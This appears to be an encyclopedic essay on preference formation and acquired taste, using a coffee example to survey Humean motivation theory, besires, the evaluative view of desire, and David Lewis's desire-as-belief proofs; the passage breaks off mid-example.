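# Preference formation and acquired taste: whether wants and beliefs are separable, and how preferences change through experience

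## What a preference is and what can change when a taste is acquired

An acquired taste is a liking for something that few people like before substantial exposure to it, such as coffee, beer, chilli, blue cheese or atonal music. Acquired tastes are part of the wider subject of preference formation, which covers how people come to rank one thing above another and why the ranking later changes. Philosophers, economists and psychologists all study it, and they disagree about what happens when someone acquires a taste. A person who has come to like coffee may have learned something about coffee or about herself, or she may simply want something she did not want before. This disagreement rests on an older one about whether wanting is different from believing.

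Take Ruth, who finds coffee revolting at 18 and loves it at 30. Saying what happened to her in between requires a few definitions.

### Belief, want, preference and taste

A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way. For example, Ruth believes that the cup in front of her holds coffee. Beliefs come in degrees, and a credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. If Ruth is fairly sure that the coffee is decaffeinated, her credence might be 0.8.

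A want, or desire, is a state that disposes someone to bring something about. A person can have this disposition without acting on it, as when Ruth at 30 wants a coffee all through a meeting but never leaves her chair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), theories of this sort are the most popular, and their more careful versions mention belief: to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Mentioning belief excludes tics, since a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter, but that doesn't mean she wants to. The definition fits less well with wishes that no action could fulfill, such as the wish never to have been born, and some philosophers prefer to define wanting by the pleasure a person takes in a prospect, or by its seeming good to her. Still, the disposition is a good place to start because it specifies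 what a want does without specifying what kind of state does it. It therefore doesn't rule out that a belief in the goodness of coffee could itself be what disposes Ruth to make some.

A preference ranks one option over another, all things considered. Ruth can want both coffee and tea, but she cannot, all things considered, prefer each to the other. It also matters what exactly she is ranking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, a consumer may prefer drinking coffee and a merchant may prefer stocking it, but neither prefers coffee as such. If the 18-year-old Ruth had a summer job in a café, she could hate drinking coffee and much prefer selling it.

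A taste is a tendency to enjoy something when one has it. Tastes influence preferences but don't fully determine them. At 30, Ruth loves coffee, but she turns it down at eleven at night because she would rather sleep.

Many economists have used "preference" more narrowly, as shorthand for a pattern of choice. On this definition, someone prefers A to B if she never picks B when she could have A. The philosophers Strohmaier and Messerli reject this definition in *Preference Change* (2023), arguing that redescribing behaviour cannot explain it. The definition is also too limited for studying acquired tastes, because we can use it to describe Ruth's change from ordering tea to ordering coffee but not to ask why she switched.

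### Basic and derived preferences

A person with a basic preference wants something for its own sake, while a derived preference depends on what she believes the thing will lead to. Strohmaier and Messerli, who call the basic kind "fundamental", illustrate the difference with a choice between two lottery tickets. You do not care which one you get until you learn that the ticket on the left is the winner. You then firmly prefer the left one because your belief has changed, but your basic preference for winning is the same as before.

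Some invented numbers show how this works for Ruth. It is the night before an exam. She values a wakeful evening at 10 and a drowsy one at 0. The flavour of coffee is worth −3 to her and the flavour of water 0. If she drinks water, she thinks, she has a 0.3 chance of staying awake. Write *p* for her credence that she will stay awake if she drinks coffee. Decision theorists work out the expected utility of an option by weighting the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up:

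- coffee: *p* × 10 − 3
- water: 0.3 × 10 + 0 = 3

So she should choose coffee once *p* is above 0.6. If *p* starts at 0.4, coffee is worth 1 and she drinks water. If a friend then convinces her that coffee works, *p* rises to 0.9, coffee is worth 6, and she drinks coffee. Her preference between the two drinks has flipped, but what she values for its own sake has not changed. If *p* instead stays at 0.4 and the value she places on the flavour rises from −3 to +3, coffee is worth 7. She drinks coffee in this case too, but because a basic preference has changed.

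Someone who sees only what Ruth orders cannot tell these two stories apart, but could do so by offering her decaffeinated coffee. Suppose it has the same flavour and no more effect on wakefulness than water. If the friend convinced her, she values it at 3 − 3 = 0 and sticks to water. If she has come to like the flavour, she values it at 3 + 3 = 6 and accepts.

This calculation follows Leonard Savage's decision theory, which separates the probabilities of states of the world from the utilities of consequences, so a change in belief alters the probabilities and a change in taste alters the utilities. Richard Jeffrey's rival theory uses a single function that gives every proposition a desirability, which is how good the person expects things to be if the proposition is true. Jeffrey's formalism does not directly distinguish basic preferences from others, so Strohmaier and Messerli look for the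 distinction in the person's mind. On their account, a preference is basic if no other preference, together with the person's beliefs, underlies or justifies it.

Strohmaier and Messerli argue that there must be some preferences that are not derived from others, because chains of justification end somewhere. Ruth, for example, wants coffee to stay awake, and wants to stay awake to pass an exam. If such a chain never ended, her finite brain would have to store infinitely many preferences, and if it looped back on itself, it would justify nothing. The philosopher Richard Bradley is more doubtful, and points out that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. But this may not show that the preference is derived. Ruth might stop liking the flavour of coffee after hearing some piece of news, even if her liking was not derived from anything while she had it.

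Many preferences are partly basic and partly a means to something else. At 30, Ruth drinks coffee for the flavour and also to wake up. One way to test whether her preference is partly basic is to ask whether she would still prefer coffee if caffeine stopped working on her.

### What may have changed between 18 and 30

The simplest possibility is that Ruth has new information. She has learned that coffee keeps her awake, she has more reason to stay awake than she used to, and she puts up with the taste. Her derived preference for coffee has changed. This hardly counts as acquiring a taste, though an observer could mistake it for one.

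She may instead have learned about her own reactions. Perhaps at 18 she drank two cups of instant coffee and concluded that she disliked coffee, when she would have enjoyed a decent espresso all along. Economists call this preference discovery, learning through experience what one's existing preferences are. It assumes that she already had a preference to discover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, a gap in someone's ranking can sometimes be resolved in only one way, which observation or reflection can uncover, and sometimes in several ways, with none fixed in advance. If several rankings were open to Ruth when she first tried espresso, then her first cups helped to form her preference rather than just reveal it.

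She may instead have gained a skill. At 18 all coffee tasted burnt to her, but by 30 she can pick out acidity, roast and fruit, so she has more to enjoy in each cup. Economists use the term "consumption capital" for the stock of skill and familiarity that past consumption builds up and that makes later consumption more rewarding.

The sensation itself may have changed. If her palate has become less sensitive to bitterness with age, the same beans now taste milder to her, and she might have liked that milder sensation at 18 too.

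Alternatively, coffee may taste as bitter to Ruth as it always did, but she now enjoys the bitterness. This possibility makes sense only if a sensation is distinct from the pleasure or displeasure it arouses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pleasure supports the distinction with both science and reflection on everyday experience, and finds a version of it in John Locke. The distinction is hard to apply because Ruth has to compare today's cup with her memory of a cup from twelve years ago, and that memory may have changed too. If she says that coffee tastes the same as ever and only her attitude has changed, she may be wrong. Blind tastings would help a little, since someone who cannot match two cups poured ten minutes apart cannot reliably judge whether two cups twelve years apart taste the same.

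A new liking for an old sensation looks like the clearest case of a change in basic preference, but it can be described in two ways. If Ruth wants the flavour of coffee for its own sake, then a basic preference has changed. If what she wants for its own sake is enjoyment, from whatever source, then that want has stayed the same for twelve years and coffee has only become a better means to it. Much of the argument between economists who think tastes change and those who think they don't is about which description to use.

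The last candidate is a second-order preference, which is a preference about one's own preferences. At 22 Ruth joins a laboratory where all the interesting conversation happens over espresso. She still dislikes espresso, but she wishes she liked it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that the ability to form such wants is what makes us persons. Most of them are probably derived from other wants, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire suggests. Ruth's certainly is, because she wants to like espresso for the sake of the company. A person can have a second-order preference years before acquiring the taste, or without ever acquiring it. The preference can also help bring the taste about, if Ruth drinks espresso every day in the hope that she will come to like it.

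These possibilities do not exclude one another, and a real Ruth would probably owe her love of coffee to several of them.

### Three questions

Three questions about cases like Ruth's are easy to run together.

1. Are wants and beliefs different states?
2. Do basic preferences stay fixed?
3. Can a change of belief change a basic preference?

People treat these questions as one because a single familiar view answers them all. It holds that wants are separate from beliefs, that our basic wants are given, and that learning affects only how we try to satisfy them. But someone can accept one part of this view and reject the rest.

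Basic preferences can still change if wants and beliefs are different states. After a stomach bug, Ruth cannot bear the smell of coffee for months, though she knows that coffee did not make her ill. She has stopped liking coffee without changing her beliefs about it. A belief can also affect a want even if the two are different states. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who receives a letter with news of a death and then loses all desire for company. The news caused a change in what she wants for its own sake. It did not give her a premise from which the new preference follows, and she has not concluded that parties are a poor means to something else she wants.

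Even if basic preferences never changed, it would not follow that wants and beliefs are different. A woman might be convinced all her life that pleasure is the only good thing. If wanting something is just believing it good, her one basic want would be a belief, and it would never change. Nor would it follow that beliefs can't affect basic preferences, since she may never have met an argument that would have changed her mind.

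If a belief can change a basic preference, that leaves open whether beliefs and preferences are different states. In the letter example, they could well be. But if wants were beliefs about what is good, new evidence about what is good would also change them, simply because beliefs are supposed to change with the evidence. If a belief has changed somebody's basic preference, it does follow that basic preferences do not all stay fixed. But a basic preference can also change without a belief changing it, as the stomach bug shows.

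All three questions bear on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. ("Final goal" is the usual term for a basic preference in writing about artificial agents.) If wanting is a kind of believing, then whatever corrects an agent's beliefs may also correct its wants, and intelligence and final goals could not vary independently. If basic preferences drift, a highly intelligent agent might have a strange final goal but not keep it. And if learning can change basic preferences, it matters a great deal whether it pushes them all in the same direction.

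Four views dominate the debate, two about whether wants and beliefs are different states and two about whether basic tastes stay fixed, so a person can hold one from each pair. The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, is the view that belief never moves anyone to act without a separate desire. Defenders of the desire-as-belief thesis claim that a rational person desires a thing exactly as strongly as she believes it to be good. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that basic tastes stay fixed while knowledge, skill and circumstances such as prices and income change over a life. Proponents of endogenous preferences hold that tastes themselves change in response to the same experiences, choices and institutions that economists use tastes to explain.

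## The view that wants and beliefs are separate states

The best-known case for separating wants from beliefs comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it cannot oppose a passion. By reason he meant the faculty that judges what is true. His "passions" include what we now call desires.

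### Hume's argument

Reasoning directs impulses that it did not create, whether it concerns abstract relations, such as those between numbers, or causes and effects. Hume's example of the first kind is a merchant who adds up his accounts with someone and cares about the total only because he wants to pay his debt. As an example of the second, Ruth can work out that coffee will keep her awake, but the causes of wakefulness wouldn't matter to her if she didn't care about being awake.

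Hume inferred that reason cannot hold a passion back. Only a contrary impulse can do that, and reason could supply one only if it could also move someone to act by itself. Hume thought that people who seem to use reason against a desire, as Ruth does when she turns down coffee at eleven at night, are acting on a calm passion. Calm passions cause so little feeling that we know them mainly by their effects, and we mistake them for reasoning. Ruth's wish to sleep would be a calm passion stronger than her wish for coffee.

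Hume's second argument is that passions do not represent anything. Being thirsty doesn't describe the world any more than being over five feet tall does, and only a description can be false. We may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when someone chooses means that won't work, but in both cases the mistake is in the belief. Hume therefore claims that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason.

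Evidence can still change what a person wants. Hume might long for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, and his longing will cease as soon as someone convinces him that it doesn't. Evidence that coffee works changed Ruth's preference on exam night in the same way. But if she already knows what coffee tastes like, on Hume's view no evidence could show that she was mistaken to value its flavour at −3.

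The second argument has a gap. Ruth's want for coffee does represent something, her drinking coffee, and the world may or may not match it. Many later defenders of Hume accept this and try to distinguish wants from beliefs by what happens when the world doesn't match them.

### Direction of fit

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record, but if "butter" was on the man's own list, the mistake is in what he bought. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. According to Lauria and Deonna (2017) in *The Nature of Desire*, a belief that doesn't match the world should change, but it would be wrong to change a desire simply because the world has frustrated it.

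Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, built an argument on this difference. It concerns motivating reasons, the psychological states that explain what someone actually does. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the idea with a person who is standing on somebody's foot. She has a reason to get off, in the sense that something counts in favour of it. But her motivating reason for staying put is that she wants to hurt him and believes that this hurts. Smith's argument runs roughly as follows:

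1. Anyone who has a motivating reason has a goal.
2. Having a goal means being in a state that the world is supposed to fit.
3. What gives a state its direction of fit is what the state tends to do. A belief that *p* tends to go out of existence when its holder perceives that not-*p*. A desire that *p* tends to endure, and disposes its holder to bring *p* about.
4. So having a goal means having a desire, and every motivating reason includes one, together with a belief about how to satisfy it.

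Suppose Ruth believes there is coffee in the pot. She lifts the lid, sees that the pot is empty, and stops believing it. If she wanted there to be coffee in the pot, she still does, and she goes to find the beans.

Step 3 is a rough generalisation. Some people keep beliefs that conflict with what they see, and some stop wanting things once they see that they don't have them. Smith's word "tends" allows for these exceptions, but it also makes the line between the two states less sharp. A more serious objection is that the step defines desire by its tendency to produce action. Lauria and Deonna call this assumption the main dogma about desire, and contrast it with an older view that to desire something is to see it as good.

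Even if all four steps are right, they leave open where the desire came from. Philip Pettit's reply, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), makes the general complaint that Smith missed the central issue between the two sides and did not settle it for the Humeans. The origin of desires matters for explaining how wants change, because every action might require a desire, as Smith concluded, while some of those desires came from beliefs alone. Griffin (2012), in *Against the taste model*, describes a view of this kind, on which we first judge that something is valuable and therefore desire it. On that view, the judgment and the desire are separate states, but the desire depends on the judgment.

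### Sinhababu's stronger version

*The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (Sinhababu 2009) states the theory as two principles. The first is that action requires a desire, and requires no mental states besides a desire and a belief about means. The second, called "Desire Out? Desire In!", is that reasoning can change a desire only if a desire is among its premises. On this principle, Ruth can reason from wanting to pass an exam to wanting coffee, but she could not reason to either want from beliefs alone.

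The second principle applies only to reasoning, so it allows cases like Strohmaier and Messerli's letter, in which news of a death ends a desire for company without serving as a premise. Sinhababu also claims only that the theory is true of humans, and he thinks agents with a different psychology are possible. His defence therefore does not directly support claims about all possible agents, such as the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed with reference to Hume.

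Critics have often complained that the Humean theory is true only because Humeans use "desire" for whatever moves people to act. Sinhababu answers by listing other things that desires do. They direct attention, grow stronger when we vividly imagine or perceive their objects, and cause pleasure or displeasure as our chances of getting what we want rise or fall. They also come in two kinds. Positive desires bring delight when we learn that we can satisfy them and disappointment when we learn that we can't, while aversions bring relief or anxiety.

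Sinhababu applies this to a teacher who stays in to mark papers while his friends go to a party. The teacher says he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do, which sounds like action without desire. But the thought of facing his students with nothing to hand back makes him anxious, and he would be relieved to have the marking done. Those feelings go with an aversion. Someone who moves away from a swarm of bees has them too, and nobody thinks a special sense of duty motivates that person. Sinhababu concludes that aversion, a kind of motive everyone already accepts, can explain what the teacher does.

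### Hume on acquired tastes

Hume treated wants as separate from beliefs and denied that reasoning can produce new basic ones, but he still allowed that basic wants can change. Two sections after his argument about reason, he wrote that nothing does more than custom and repetition to turn pain into pleasure and pleasure into pain.

He says that when we first meet something unfamiliar, our minds have trouble taking it in. This difficulty agitates us, which intensifies whatever pleasure or pain we feel. With repetition, the agitation fades and the thing becomes easier to take in. A moderate degree of ease is pleasant in itself, and this pleasure can be strong enough to give us "a relish in time for what at first was most harsh and disagreeable". On this account, Ruth's first coffee was so bad partly because the taste was new to her. Later the agitation faded, and she began to enjoy her familiarity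 with the taste.

If the same process goes too far, music or good food becomes too easy, and it bores us and may come to repel us. Hume adds that custom creates no inclination towards things that are entirely disagreeable, so he would not expect people to acquire a taste for just anything.

He offered no experiments, and his talk of agitated "spirits" comes from the physiology of his time. Still, his account shows that someone can consistently hold that reasoning never creates a basic want and that drinking coffee every day might create one. It is less clear whether he thought the basic want itself had changed. He traces many desires to the prospect of pleasure or pain, and if Ruth's basic want is for pleasure, custom has only given her another source of it. But he also thought that some desires, such as an injured person's desire for revenge, do not depend on expecting pleasure.

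### Wants that come from reasoning

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel divided desires into motivated ones, which we arrive at by deliberating, and unmotivated ones, which we don't. Humeans think any chain of motivated desires must start from an unmotivated one, but Nagel disagreed. Philippa Foot, defending him, used the case of a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. According to Nagel, we can say the man wants to avoid being hungry tomorrow simply because the thought of that hunger moves him to act. This doesn't show that the desire helped to cause the action, since his belief about tomorrow may have been enough. By the same reasoning, a belief that someone else is in pain might move him to help even if he had no prior desire to help anyone.

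Pigden replies in *A Niggle at Nagel* that the argument defeats at most one bad argument for the Humean view. The mistake in that one is to infer directly from "he acted in order to avoid hunger, so he must have wanted to avoid it" that the want was a cause. The want could still have been a cause, even though this inference fails. If Ruth has sunburn, for example, the sun caused the burn, even though it follows from the word "sunburn" that the sun burned her. Pigden seems right, but his reply doesn't favor either view. To get further, the two sides have to ask which view better explains how people acquire new wants.

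In *Impartial Reason* (1983), Stephen Darwall describes Roberta, who grows up comfortably in a small town, only vaguely aware that people suffer. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States who have lung disease, low wages and employers who break the law to keep out unions. Shocked and dismayed, she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks that her vivid awareness of the workers' suffering explains her new desire to help, and that she needn't have had an earlier desire to relieve suffering.

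Sinhababu thinks that she had an aversion to other people's suffering all along. We would expect someone with that aversion to feel shock and dismay on discovering that there is more suffering than she thought. She had rarely noticed the aversion because nothing had activated it. Sinhababu compares this to his own strong desire for his mother to be safe, which he doesn't think about on most days. He then imagines a man called Pinkerton, who dislikes working-class people and has a sadistic streak. Pinkerton sees the same film, pictures the workers' situation just as vividly, and looks for a summer job as one of management's anti-union thugs.

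Pinkerton's case shows that the information alone doesn't produce Roberta's want in everybody, but it doesn't show that the two of them differ in their desires. Darwall could say that Roberta has a sensitivity that Pinkerton lacks, and Sinhababu would answer that this sensitivity consists at least partly of a desire. Roberta's dismay doesn't settle the matter either, because it comes during the film and we can't infer from it what she wanted beforehand. Sinhababu argues mainly from simplicity. Both sides accept that hunger, thirst and lust are desires that no reasoning created, and there is no equally uncontroversial case of a desire that came from reasoning alone. So if prior desires can explain Roberta's want, we don't need a second process. That is a reasonable way to choose between theories that explain a case equally well. But a Humean who can posit an unnoticed desire whenever he needs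 one can explain almost any case, and the explanation is more convincing when there is independent evidence of the desire.

### The virtuous person

John McDowell took Nagel's argument further in a 1978 paper on moral requirements. He thought a virtuous person who sees that someone needs help doesn't need a separate desire to help. We can say that she wants to help, but only because we already understand her as acting on what she sees. He also thought nobody could share her view of the situation and see no reason to act as she does. If so, someone who walks past has missed something she sees.

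A Humean will say that Pinkerton shares Roberta's view of the workers but wants something else. McDowell's defenders will say that he doesn't really share it, because he fails to see the suffering as a reason to help. To decide between them, we would need to tell whether two people see a situation the same way without looking at what each is moved to do. We can ask Pinkerton what the workers earn, how ill they are and how it feels to be that ill. If he gets everything right and a defender of McDowell still insists that he has missed something, the claim risks becoming true by definition. Pigden makes a similar complaint about philosophers who hold that anyone unmoved by moral facts is thereby irrational. He imagines a rational mantis from Mars that likes the taste of human brains and knows that eating his would be wrong. If this knowledge doesn't move the mantis, one can always declare that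 the mantis isn't really rational, but that doesn't explain how the knowledge could have stopped it.

### Besires

Other opponents of Hume propose that some states, called besires, are both beliefs and desires. PhilPapers' *Desire and motivation* lists besire theorists as one of the two main groups that reject the Humean theory. On their view, a nurse's conviction that she ought to comfort a frightened patient might both represent comforting him as right and move her to do it.

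Smith's account of direction of fit is consistent with besires, single states that are both beliefs and desires. On that account, a belief that *p* tends to vanish when its holder perceives that not-*p*, while a desire that *p* tends to endure. No state can do both for the same proposition, but a besire can concern two different propositions. A nurse's conviction that it is right to comfort a patient could vanish if she learned that comforting him was not right, and endure when she saw that she had not comforted him yet.

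A better reply is that the belief can survive without the motive, which suggests that they are two states. Suppose the nurse becomes depressed. She still believes that she ought to comfort frightened patients, and would say so if anyone asked, but she no longer feels any motivation to do it. Ordinary weakness of will is less convincing evidence, because only a case in which the motive is gone altogether shows that the belief can exist without it. Sinhababu describes watching a television rerun at two in the morning while telling himself that he should go to bed, because he wants to attend a workshop the next day. He acts against his judgment, but his motive to go to bed may still be there and just be weaker than his motive to keep watching.

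A besire theorist might answer that the depressed nurse's belief has changed too, because she no longer sees her patients' fear as she used to. This is the same reply McDowell gives, and it needs the same independent check. The theorist might instead say that a besire moves people only when nothing interferes, and that depression interferes. But Bromwich, who herself argues that beliefs can motivate on their own, points out that if motivation also requires factors outside the moral belief, it is no longer clear that the belief contains the motive.

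The idea of besires fits moral convictions more naturally than it fits tastes. Ruth stopped liking coffee after a stomach bug, and a besire theorist would have trouble finding a belief that she lost at the same time.

### What would count against separation

Sinhababu's version of the theory implies that nobody can reason from a new belief to a new basic want without an earlier want. In a convincing counterexample, the new want would have to be basic, so it should survive when the person learns that what she wants no longer leads to anything else she cares about. Researchers would have to measure her wants before her belief changed, because otherwise a Humean could posit a suitable earlier want afterwards. In Roberta's case, they could find out before the film how much she minds when strangers suffer. The new belief would also have to affect her as a premise in her reasoning, not in the way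 that a letter about a death puts someone off parties.

One convert would prove little, since she might have had a want that the researchers failed to measure. If people with Pinkerton's wants regularly joined the boycott for the workers' own sake after seeing the film, that would be much harder for a Humean to explain. Wants and beliefs might still be different states, but they would no longer vary independently.

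Humeans could also reply by appealing to the "general appetite to good" that Hume listed among the calm passions. Someone with this appetite would come to want whatever she believed was good, and a Humean could count each new want as derived from the appetite. But then her wants would follow her beliefs about goodness almost as closely as they would if wanting something were simply believing it good.

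## The view that wanting something is believing it good

If a "general appetite to good" makes Ruth want whatever she believes to be good, a simpler theory would leave the appetite out. On that theory, wanting a thing is judging it good, or having it appear good to you.

### Wanting as seeing something good

Lauria and Deonna call this view the evaluative conception of desire and trace it back at least to Aristotle. They suggest that it captures something missing from the idea that a desire is just an inclination to act. A man who says he longs to see Juliet seems to tell us more than that he is inclined to go where she is. On the evaluative conception, he also tells us that seeing her seems good to him in some way.

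Philosophers who hold this view disagree about what sort of evaluation a desire is. Some think it is a judgment. Alex Gregory, in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's book, considers the related idea that desires are beliefs about what we have reason to do. Graham Oddie, who also has a chapter in the book, thinks a desire is an appearance of value. On his view, coffee seems good to Ruth when she wants it, much as a stick half under water looks bent, and it can still seem good after she has judged otherwise. This fits her experience at eleven at night, when she thinks a coffee would be a mistake and wants one anyway. Someone who thinks desires are judgments has to say that she makes two, that coffee would be good in one respect and bad overall.

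On either version, acquiring a taste can be a way of discovering what is good about something. Coffee already had something good about it when Ruth was 18, but she needed practice before she could taste it. Similarly, a listener who comes to love a string quartet that once sounded like noise will usually say that it was good all along. Griffin calls this the Perception Model, on which we desire things because they are valuable. He contrasts it with the Taste Model, on which we desire certain things because of the kind of creatures we are, and they become valuable because we desire them.

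The Perception Model is more convincing for quartets than for coffee. If Ruth's brother still hates coffee at 40, it sounds odd to say that he is mistaken. One could reply that the value lies in the enjoyment coffee gives people with the right palate, and that he lacks that palate.

Ruth's stomach bug is a problem for the judgment version as well as for besire theorists, because she could have gone off coffee while still judging it good. Oddie can say that coffee stopped appearing good to her. His version makes wants something like evidence for beliefs about value, as the look of a thing is evidence of its colour. It doesn't make wants beliefs, because an appearance is not a belief.

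### The desire-as-belief thesis

In *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988), the philosopher David Lewis describes a department choosing between two candidates for a job. Neiss is your affable and fair-minded old friend. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean will say that your belief moved you to act against your desire. Lewis, a Humean, replies that you acted on a desire to hire the best candidate. He calls this desire cold, unlike your warm desire for the pleasure of having Neiss as a colleague, and says that cold desires can move us too.

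An anti-Humean can answer that a cold desire looks a lot like a belief about what is good if it always accompanies that belief. Lewis turned to decision theory to get further. In *Desire as belief II* (1999, first published in 1996), he put Hume's point this way: our actions serve our values according to our credences. Values and credences both come in degrees, so we can ask whether the degrees match.

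Let *A* be the proposition that there will be coffee at tomorrow's meeting, and let *G* be the proposition that it would be good if there were. Write P for Ruth's credences and V for how desirable she finds things, on a scale from 0 to 1. The desire-as-belief thesis is that if she is rational,

V(*A*) = P(*G*)

and likewise for every other proposition and the corresponding claim that it would be good. If Ruth is 80 percent sure that coffee at the meeting would be good, its desirability for her is 0.8. If she then hears that coffee makes her colleagues quarrelsome and her credence in *G* drops to 0.3, the desirability of *A* drops to 0.3 as well, without help from any separate desire.

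### Lewis's proof

Lewis argued that no rational person could satisfy this equation except in trivial cases. The simpler of his two proofs, from the 1996 paper, goes like this:

1. The equation holds for every rational set of credences, so it must still hold after Ruth learns something new.
2. Suppose she learns that *A* is true. She updates by conditioning, the standard Bayesian rule, which makes her new credence in *G* equal to her old credence in *G* given *A*, written P(*G* | *A*). By step 1, the desirability of *A* is now P(*G* | *A*).
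3. Learning that *A* is true does not change how desirable *A* is. This assumption is called Invariance.
4. The desirability of *A* was P(*G*) before and is P(*G* | *A*) now, so those two numbers must be equal. In other words, *G* must be independent of *A*.
5. Steps 1 to 4 apply to every rational set of credences. But conditioning can turn credences that make *G* independent of *A* into credences that don't.

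In a numerical example of the last step, Ruth starts with a credence of 1/4 in each of the four possible combinations. A colleague she trusts completely then tells her that if there is no coffee tomorrow, they will be missing something good. This rules out the combination in which there is no coffee and coffee would not have been good, so Ruth has learned "*A* or *G*".

| | Before | After learning "*A* or *G*" |
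|---|---|---|
| Coffee, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Coffee, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No coffee, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No coffee, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the remark, P(*G*) is 1/2. P(*G* | *A*) is also 1/2, because *G* is true in half of the cases with coffee. After the remark, P(*G*) is 2/3, but P(*G* | *A*) is still 1/2, since the colleague ruled out none of the cases with coffee.

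According to the desire-as-belief thesis, coffee at the meeting now has a desirability of 2/3, which must fall to 1/2 if Ruth sees coffee on the agenda. But under Invariance, its desirability can't change. Since Ruth has done nothing irrational, Lewis concluded that the thesis is false.

The mismatch is larger in an example from Bradley and List's *Desire-as-belief revisited* (2009), in which a person learns that *A* and *G* are not both true. With the same starting credences, P(*G*) becomes 1/3 and P(*G* | *A*) becomes 0. So it doesn't help to claim only that desirability is close or proportional to credence in goodness, as Hájek and Pettit point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004). Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi added another negative result, stated in the title of their paper, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995).

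Oddie didn't think Lewis's first proof was sound, but he said that if it were, it would come as near as any argument could to refuting realism about value. He worried because an ideal person would surely keep her desires in harmony with her beliefs about what is good, and Lewis's result implies that nobody can do this and remain rational.

### Price's conditional version

Huw Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replaced Ruth's credence in *G* with her credence in *G* given *A*:

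V(*A*) = P(*G* | *A*)

There is also a good reason to prefer this equation that doesn't depend on Lewis's proof. Suppose the meeting's organiser knows the room and the people well. If she orders coffee, that is a sign that coffee would be a good idea, so P(*G* | *A*) is higher than P(*G*). When Ruth asks herself how glad she would be to have coffee at the meeting, she should consider the cases in which the organiser has ordered it.

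Price's equation also avoids the contradiction. In the table, P(*G* | *A*) is 1/2 both before and after the colleague's remark, and it stays at 1/2 if Ruth then learns that there will be coffee. Once she is certain of *A*, her credence in *G* given *A* equals her credence in *G*, which conditioning on *A* has set to her earlier credence in *G* given *A*. So the equation always agrees with Invariance, even when *G* is not independent of *A*.

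It is less clear that this refutes Hume. If *G* is just the proposition that things will turn out well, the equation describes a person whose one standing desire is for things to turn out well, and who wants coffee to the extent that she expects things to turn out well if she has it. Hume's view allows for such a person.

### Keeping facts and values apart

Bradley and List save the original equation in a different way. They describe each possibility as a pair of states, one covering all the ordinary facts and the other everything about what is good. They assume that a person's credence in any pair is her credence in the factual state multiplied by her credence in the evaluative one. If *A* is purely factual and *G* purely evaluative, *G* is independent of *A* and stays independent however many facts she learns. Lewis's proof works only if she learns something like "*A* or *G*", which mixes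 the two.

This proves that the equation and Invariance can both hold in nontrivial cases. But the construction has serious drawbacks. People do learn mixed things, such as the colleague's remark. It also implies that learning a fact never changes a person's mind about what is good. If tasting coffee for twelve years counts as learning facts about it, Ruth couldn't have learned from those years that coffee is good, and the evaluative view was attractive partly because it allowed for such learning.

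Bradley and List don't claim that the construction always applies. They would give up Invariance where facts and values are correlated, as with the well-informed organiser. If a fact is evidence about its own goodness, they don't find it surprising that a person values it differently once she knows it is true.

### Letting "good" change its meaning

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it holds *G* fixed. It assumes that "coffee at the meeting would be good" expresses the same proposition before and after Ruth learns something. On some theories of value it doesn't. G. E. Moore described one such view, on which calling something good means that the speaker approves of it. If Ruth's attitudes shift when she hears her colleague's remark, the content of her sentence may shift too. The 2/3 in the example would then be her credence in what the sentence used to mean, and the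 proof would allow her credence in what it means now to match her desire.

Lewis anticipated this move and thought it too easy. Whatever the desirability of *A* is, Ruth will almost always have exactly that credence in some proposition. Calling that proposition "*A* is good" makes the equation true, but only because we picked the proposition to fit. Hájek and Pettit reply that an easy defence can still succeed, and that some theories give independent reasons for letting the content shift. They rely most on the case of "right". Many philosophers think the right option for a person is the one that does best by her own lights, given her credences, so what makes an option right for her changes whenever her credences do.

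A familiar objection is that people who disagree about what is good would each be reporting their own approval, and so would not be contradicting each other. Hájek and Pettit answer that if we assume our minds work alike, a difference in approval is a sign that one of us has formed an attitude badly, which gives us something to discuss.

That may be enough for arguments between people, but it changes what an acquired taste is. At 18 Ruth says that coffee isn't good, and at 30 she says that it is. If each remark only reports whether she approves of coffee at the time, both are true, and she hasn't discovered at 30 anything that she denied at 18. Wanting coffee can still be the same as believing it good, but we can no longer say that she came to see value that was there all along.

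### Does learning that something is true leave its desirability alone?

In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) argue against step 3. Lewis was using Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of a proposition is usually understood as its news value, or how much a person would welcome learning that it is true. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that Invariance is false on this understanding.

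In Jeffrey's theory, desirabilities average out. Ruth is certain that there either will or won't be coffee, so this is no news to her, and we can set its desirability at 0. (Lewis's proof uses a scale from 0 to 1, but what matters here is only that the value of no news stays constant.) So

V(*A*) × P(*A*) + V(not *A*) × P(not *A*) = 0

Suppose that coffee at the meeting is worth 8 units more to Ruth than no coffee.

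- If her credence in coffee is 0.5, then coffee has a desirability of 4 and no coffee has −4.
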